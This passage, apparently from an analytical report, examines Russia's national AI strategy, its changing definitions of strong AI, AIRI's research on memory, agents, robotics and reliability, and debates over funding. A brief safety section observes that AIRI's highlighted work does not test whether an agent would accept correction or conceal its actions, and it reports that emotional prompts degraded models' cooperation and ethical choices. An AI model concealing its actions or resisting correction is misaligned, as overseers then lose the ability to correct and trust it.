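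OmniFusion matched or beat LLaVA, an open foreign model, on ten benchmarks, although OmniFusion's language model had 7 billion parameters and LLaVA's had 13 billion. AIRI gives no individual scores in its account. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to AIRI's own work, since a newer language model can outperform an older one twice its size even without an adapter. At the time, OmniFusion worked reliably in English, and AIRI was still training it to be fluent in Russian.

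In its work on agents that act, AIRI has mostly divided the job between a planner and a controller. In its IGOR system, a large language model turns a written instruction into a high-level plan, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning carries out the steps. For example, if someone asked for a small tower in a virtual world, the language model would list which blocks to place and in what order, and the agent would work out how to move and place them. This resembles the strategy's third priority, breaking down difficult tasks autonomously.

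AIRI reports that IGOR outperformed the top entries from a NeurIPS competition in IGLU, a virtual environment for following instructions, and beat a leading method called Dynalang in Crafter, a survival game. The results support the division of labour, but they don't show that a controller trained in one environment would be useful in the other.

In 2023, AIRI tested a language-model planner on a robot at a test site with Sber's robotics centre. Another system, SkillFusion, gives a robot both hand-written and learned skills for the same task and picks the one it estimates will be more useful at that moment. According to the Russian edition, it produced the best solution in the 2023 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest. In 2024, AIRI tested a transformer that steers a real mobile robot around moving obstacles.

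AIRI's researchers have also developed a counterpart to the strategy's bees and ants, methods that let many robots find their way through a shared space without a central controller. Each robot plans a route and adjusts it to the neighbours it can detect. The researchers tested one of these methods on a simulated warehouse with up to 192 robots. The result is useful for logistics but, like the bees and ants in the decree, is only loosely linked to human-like intelligence.

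### Comparison with the leading systems

AIRI's experiments are very small by 2026 standards. Its memory results come mainly from BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, all developed by American companies. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but they do publish context windows. The models in the Prolog test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accept between 256,000 and 1 million tokens.

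On length alone, AIRI's 50 million tokens still looks impressive next to those figures, but the model that set this record answers only one kind of question, about where people and objects are. A leading model can summarise a contract, correct a program and discuss a photograph with the same weights. Under the strategy's own definitions, AIRI's model is weak AI, and the leading models are much closer to strong AI, though they still fail on long chains of reasoning.

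AIRI's aims also differ from those of frontier companies, which each put their research into one general product and pay for ever larger training runs. AIRI has published separate components, tests and datasets, which anyone can use. This is a reasonable choice for an institute of a few hundred people, and BABILong shows that such work can influence researchers elsewhere. But it makes AIRI a contributor to the general field rather than a competitor in building AGI, despite the primary goal stated in its 2023 report.

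### Interpretability and safety

AIRI has a research group for "reliable and secure intelligent systems", and several of its other groups study how models work or fail. One interpretability study found that successive layers of many transformers have a nearly linear relationship, so a simple formula can replace some of them. Replacing 5–10% of the layers made no significant difference to benchmark results. The finding describes part of a model's structure, and replacing layers reduces the computation needed to run the model, but the study doesn't explain why a model gives a particular answer.

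The work on reliability has more immediate uses. LM-Polygraph, a 2023 software library, estimates how uncertain a language model is, so that a service can withhold answers that are probably wrong. A 2024 follow-up estimated uncertainty for individual tokens to find doubtful claims within an answer. AIRI's researchers have also looked for signs of machine-written text. They measured the number of independent directions in which a text's internal representation varies, and found about nine for human writing in several alphabetic languages and about 1.5 fewer for AI writing.

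A watermarking method from 2024 helps a model's owner show that a copy was stolen. It finds unusual inputs on which a stolen copy will probably give the same answers as the original.

The study closest to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, tested how emotional prompts affect language models' behaviour in strategic games and ethical dilemmas. Negative emotions in particular made the models less cooperative and their ethical decisions worse. The models' reactions were mostly unlike those of humans, which is a reason for caution about using them as negotiators or counsellors.

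"Self-alignment" also appears in AIRI's 2024 scheme for applied AGI. But none of the results that AIRI highlighted for 2023 or 2024 concerns the control of a highly capable system, for example whether an agent would accept correction or conceal its actions. AIRI's researchers may have covered such questions in less prominent papers. The 2019 strategy included a warning that strong AI could have negative consequences, so one would expect an institute pursuing strong AI to feature the subject more prominently.

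## The 2024 revision and Russian policy on strong AI since

At an AI conference on 24 November 2023, Putin announced that he would soon approve a new edition of the strategy. He said AI had grown so quickly that the document needed substantial amendments, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He wanted more research on large language models and on generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. The 2019 list of AI technologies did not name either. He also told the government and companies to increase the capacity of Russia's supercomputers at least tenfold.

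Putin signed Decree 124 on 15 February 2024. TASS reported that it made about 40 pages of changes. The amended text lists new problems, including too little computing power, too few skilled people and too little innovative research. It attributes them to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" (sanctions) and to other market changes in 2022 and 2023. The shortage of computing power matters especially for strong AI, because the most general systems so far have come from very large training runs.

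The revision also set targets for 2030. Annual sales of services for developing and running AI should grow from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion. Universities should produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,000, and citizens' trust in AI should rise from 55% to 80%. As with the 2019 indicators, none of these targets measures progress towards strong AI.

### The new definitions

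The 2019 strategy defined strong AI in a paragraph that contrasted it with existing systems. The revision gives it a separate entry in the list of terms, defining it as a type of AI that can perform various tasks, interact with a person and adapt to changing conditions "without human involvement". The legal scholar Nikolay Arkhiereev quotes the entry in *Искусственный интеллект: понятие, характеристики* (2025).

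The new wording no longer requires the system to think, which was the one requirement that couldn't be tested. It also drops the phrase "like a person", the only hint of how well a system had to perform, so a machine that does twenty tasks badly would now meet the first requirement. The revision is stricter on adaptation because it rules out human help, which the 2019 text did not.

The 2024 revision changed the wording of the general definition of AI more than its meaning. In 2019, AI had to achieve results "at least comparable" to those of human intellectual work, which already included better results. The results must now be comparable to human ones or exceed them. The definition of prospective AI techniques still mentions "universal (strong)" AI and is as broad as before.

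Osadchuk, whose organisation helped with the revision, paraphrases its definitions of large models. A large foundation model has at least one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and serves many different tasks. A large generative model can interpret and create several kinds of data, such as text, images and video. The parameter threshold is low enough that even the small Llama model in AIRI's memory experiments passes it.

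The new terms leave a gap between weak and strong AI. A model that serves many different tasks isn't weak AI, which can solve only narrowly specialised ones, and it isn't strong AI unless it can also adapt independently. The models that prompted the revision therefore fit neither of the strategy's two original categories.

Osadchuk writes that the strategy also covers forming the conditions for creating strong AI, and that it supports work on new architectures for large foundation models. "Forming conditions" is a looser commitment than creating the system, since building a data centre could fulfil it. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a summary of the decree, lists principles for AI in general, such as security, respect for human autonomy and a risk-based approach.

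### Three definitions and a current agent

Putin gave his own definition of strong AI on 11 December 2024 at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference. He said that a growing number of experts expect progress in reasoning to lead to strong AI in the foreseeable future, and described it as technologies that "will surpass humans in key activities" (President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024, Kremlin transcript).

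| Definition | What the system must do | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 strategy | Solve various tasks, think, interact, adapt to changing conditions | "Like a person" |
| 2024 revision | Perform various tasks, interact with a person, adapt to changing conditions independently | None |
| Putin, December 2024 | Carry out "key activities" | Must surpass people |

A leading general-purpose agent of 2026 can clearly perform various tasks. For example, Anthropic's Claude, given a web browser and a computer on which to write and run programs, can check a lease, write a program and plan a week of meals. An examiner could test this ability with unfamiliar tasks from different fields. Interaction is also easy to check. The examiner can make an ambiguous request and see whether the agent asks a sensible question and acts on the answer.

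Adaptation takes more care to test. Suppose the agent is booking rooms for a conference and the booking site changes its forms halfway through. An examiner can count the attempts the agent needs and leave its questions unanswered to see whether it copes alone. Leading agents often manage this on short jobs but struggle more when they have a lot to keep track of, as LOCA-bench showed for an older Claude model.

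Long-term adaptation is even harder. The model's weights do not change while it works, so it can use what it learned on one task in the next only if it saves notes or its developer retrains it. An agent may therefore adapt without human involvement over an afternoon but not over several years, because people will probably have to train a new version in that time.

The agent writes out intermediate steps and uses them to reach its answers, but someone who agrees with Searle would still deny that it "thinks". "Like a person" can be tested once someone specifies which person, such as an average adult or a professional in each field.

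Putin's definition depends on which activities count as key, and he didn't list them. The agent would do very well if the list consisted of mathematics and programming, but fail if it included nursing or bricklaying. He also said that AI already completes in minutes some processes that used to take years, so by his own account it may satisfy part of the definition.

The 2024 definition is the easiest to meet, and one could reasonably argue that the best agents already meet it on short jobs. Osadchuk's view that strong AI remains out of reach depends on a much higher standard, the ability to solve any task a person can. That requirement is his own and isn't in the definition Arkhiereev quotes.

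### The race and the research agenda

Putin told the 2024 conference that Russians had a duty to act as "equal participants in the global race" to create strong AI. He also said that Russia must become a world leader in both creating and using AI, a more ambitious goal than equal participation. He praised three Russian researchers by name, including AIRI's director, Ivan Oseledets.

He gave "worldview sovereignty" as a reason. He argued that the people who design AI are guided by their own values, language and history, so Russia must create such technologies itself, with willing partners, if it wants to determine its own future. This is a reasonable argument for training good Russian language models but a weaker one for joining a race to strong AI, because a much less capable model could also reflect Russian culture.

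Putin also proposed an international foresight, a structured discussion in which experts set out which research will matter and when. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko had already chaired a government foresight session on fundamental AI research on 30 May 2024, according to Институт развития информационного общества's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024). The 2024 foresight divided the field into 10 areas, 37 subareas and 127 tasks.

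Its successor drew on 21 sessions and more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. The resulting report, AI Alliance Russia's *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), also has 10 areas, and one of them is "Elements of AGI". The working groups followed the themes of the 2024 foresight, so AGI was probably on the earlier list too. The area has five parts:

- reasoning and reflection, including ways for a model to check its own conclusions;
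- lifelong learning, without the loss of earlier skills;
- hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with logic and stores of knowledge;
- embodiment, or learning by acting in a real or simulated world;
- modelling the brain and mind.

Some of this repeats the 2019 research priorities, but the foresight explicitly presents its five lines of research as components of AGI. Its experts expect progress to come from the convergence of these lines, with agents and continuous learning advancing fastest over the next three to five years. They expect brain models to take longer but, unlike Kalyaev, see them as a possible way to reduce energy use.

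The foresight treats the definition of AGI as unsettled. Its practical criterion is whether systems can solve complex problems in fields such as science, medicine and engineering with limited data and resources, while remaining safe and trustworthy. This is more demanding than the decree's definition and gives researchers something more concrete to work on, though neither sets a threshold for success. Safety is a separate area in the foresight, with alignment as its first subarea.

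### Money and computing power

Decree 124 gave the government until 1 July 2024 to include the federal project in a new national project on the data economy, as DataGuidance notes. The national project began on 1 January 2025 and runs to 2030, according to Arkhiereev. The Ministry of Digital Development has been responsible for AI policy since August 2024.

Federal executive bodies spent 19.1 billion roubles on AI purchases from 2019 to 2023, according to a government centre's report that Vladimir Betelin cites in *Научные проблемы обеспечения технологического суверенитета в области технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2024). Equipment and software accounted for 59% of this. Another 29% paid for research, which mostly meant describing possible systems and judging whether they were worthwhile. Only 12%, or about 2.3 billion roubles (about $25 million at the exchange rate of early 2024),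 went to developing AI systems. The figures exclude what Sber and other companies spend on their own models.

At AI Journey in 2024, Gref said that Shanghai's government had announced a fund of 100 billion yuan, or more than $10 billion, for AI, biomedicine and chips. Russia's 2030 target for annual sales of AI services is much smaller, equivalent to about $656 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one is an investment fund for three industries and the other is annual sales in one, but the difference suggests how hard it would be for Russia to compete in AI as an equal.

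Even the tenfold increase in supercomputer capacity would have a limited effect. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training text. With ten times the computing power, a laboratory could train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. That would help Russian developers, but they would close the gap with foreign competitors only if those competitors expanded more slowly.

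### Should the state pay for strong AI?

Betelin, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the scientific director of one of its computing institutes, wants a much narrower policy. He proposes that a Russian AI system be developed mainly for its economic effect. Developers would compare the cost of solving a class of problems with AI to the cost of solving it with existing technology. They would also have to justify their methods mathematically, including by proving that their neural networks are stable.

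His mathematical argument contrasts the data in chess with the data in medical imaging. A chess position has at most 32 pieces on 64 squares, so a computer can represent it exactly, and a program that works with such positions can have a theoretical justification. Betelin treats a medical image as an object with infinitely many dimensions, of which a computer can store only a finite part. The program's conclusions from that part may be wrong about the original, and nobody can predict when. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed a method for such problems called regularisation, which adds conditions so that a small error in the data causes only a small error in the answer. Betelin says that developers avoid this method because it is difficult and expensive. Instead they use foreign neural networks, which are built largely by trial and error and come without guarantees.

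Betelin's example is Aida, a diagnostic assistant for Moscow's clinics that identified the 95 most common diagnoses with 87% accuracy in tests. He calculates that with 15 million visits a year, a 13% error rate would produce about 2 million wrong diagnoses, compared with the 70,000 medical errors a year that the Health Ministry reports. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because Aida offers suggestions alongside a doctor's own diagnosis and Betelin doesn't say how often doctors would be wrong on the same test.

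Betelin doesn't mention strong AI, but his rule would exclude it. He would define AI as technology for solving specific classes of practical problems, whereas strong AI is meant to handle problems nobody has specified in advance. Nobody could calculate strong AI's economic effect beforehand either.

The rule makes sense when a ministry buys a finished product, and Betelin has good reason to complain that the government centre's report contains no results from the research that federal bodies paid for. The rule suits basic research less well, because the benefits are often unknown until long after the work ends. A proof of stability would also offer less protection than he suggests, because a stable diagnostic program can still be wrong, for instance when the disease has left no trace on the scan.

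Osadchuk argues for strong AI as a research tool because it could combine knowledge from many fields, whereas ordinary AI can't easily apply what it has learned in one field to another. A historian studying a famine, for example, could use one system that understood crop diseases, grain prices and parish registers. He adds that strong AI could suggest new hypotheses and build complex models of social and cultural change.

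This suggests a reply to Betelin, although Osadchuk doesn't make it. Researchers can test a hypothesis before they rely on it, so a system that is often wrong may still be useful to them. But generating hypotheses is a poor argument for strong AI in particular, because specialised models can already propose the mathematical expressions, molecules and genetic variants that Osadchuk gives as examples. Combining knowledge across fields is a better argument, though general-purpose language models now do some of this without meeting his definition of strong AI. He also warns that using any AI in the humanities may lead researchers to favour questions that AI can handle and neglect the others.

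### Policy in 2026

On 10 April 2026 Putin announced a committee to develop Russia's AI strategy and coordinate the work, according to GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026). At AI Journey on 26 November he proposed updating the strategy to cover the period to 2036, Izvestia reported. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy.

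Greater autonomy brings AI closer to the 2024 definition, which requires AI to adapt without human involvement. But in Profil's summary, the speech was about sovereign Russian models, reorganising businesses around AI and protecting the country's infrastructure from foreign dependence. Putin also warned about employees' "shadow" use of AI at work. Izvestia and Profil did not include strong AI among the speech's main points, though he may have mentioned it.

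Legislation has moved slowly. By Arkhiereev's count, about 80 official documents mentioned AI in September 2019 and more than 1,200 did in May 2025. Yet in 2025 several groups were still drafting a general law on AI, and the government was preparing a new regulation plan to follow the one that ran until 2024. In November 2026, Putin spoke again about the need to improve the rules.

If a future law placed special duties on developers of strong AI, the 2024 definition would be too vague to enforce. A developer could say that its agent didn't adapt well enough to qualify, while a regulator could apply the same definition to almost any capable agent.
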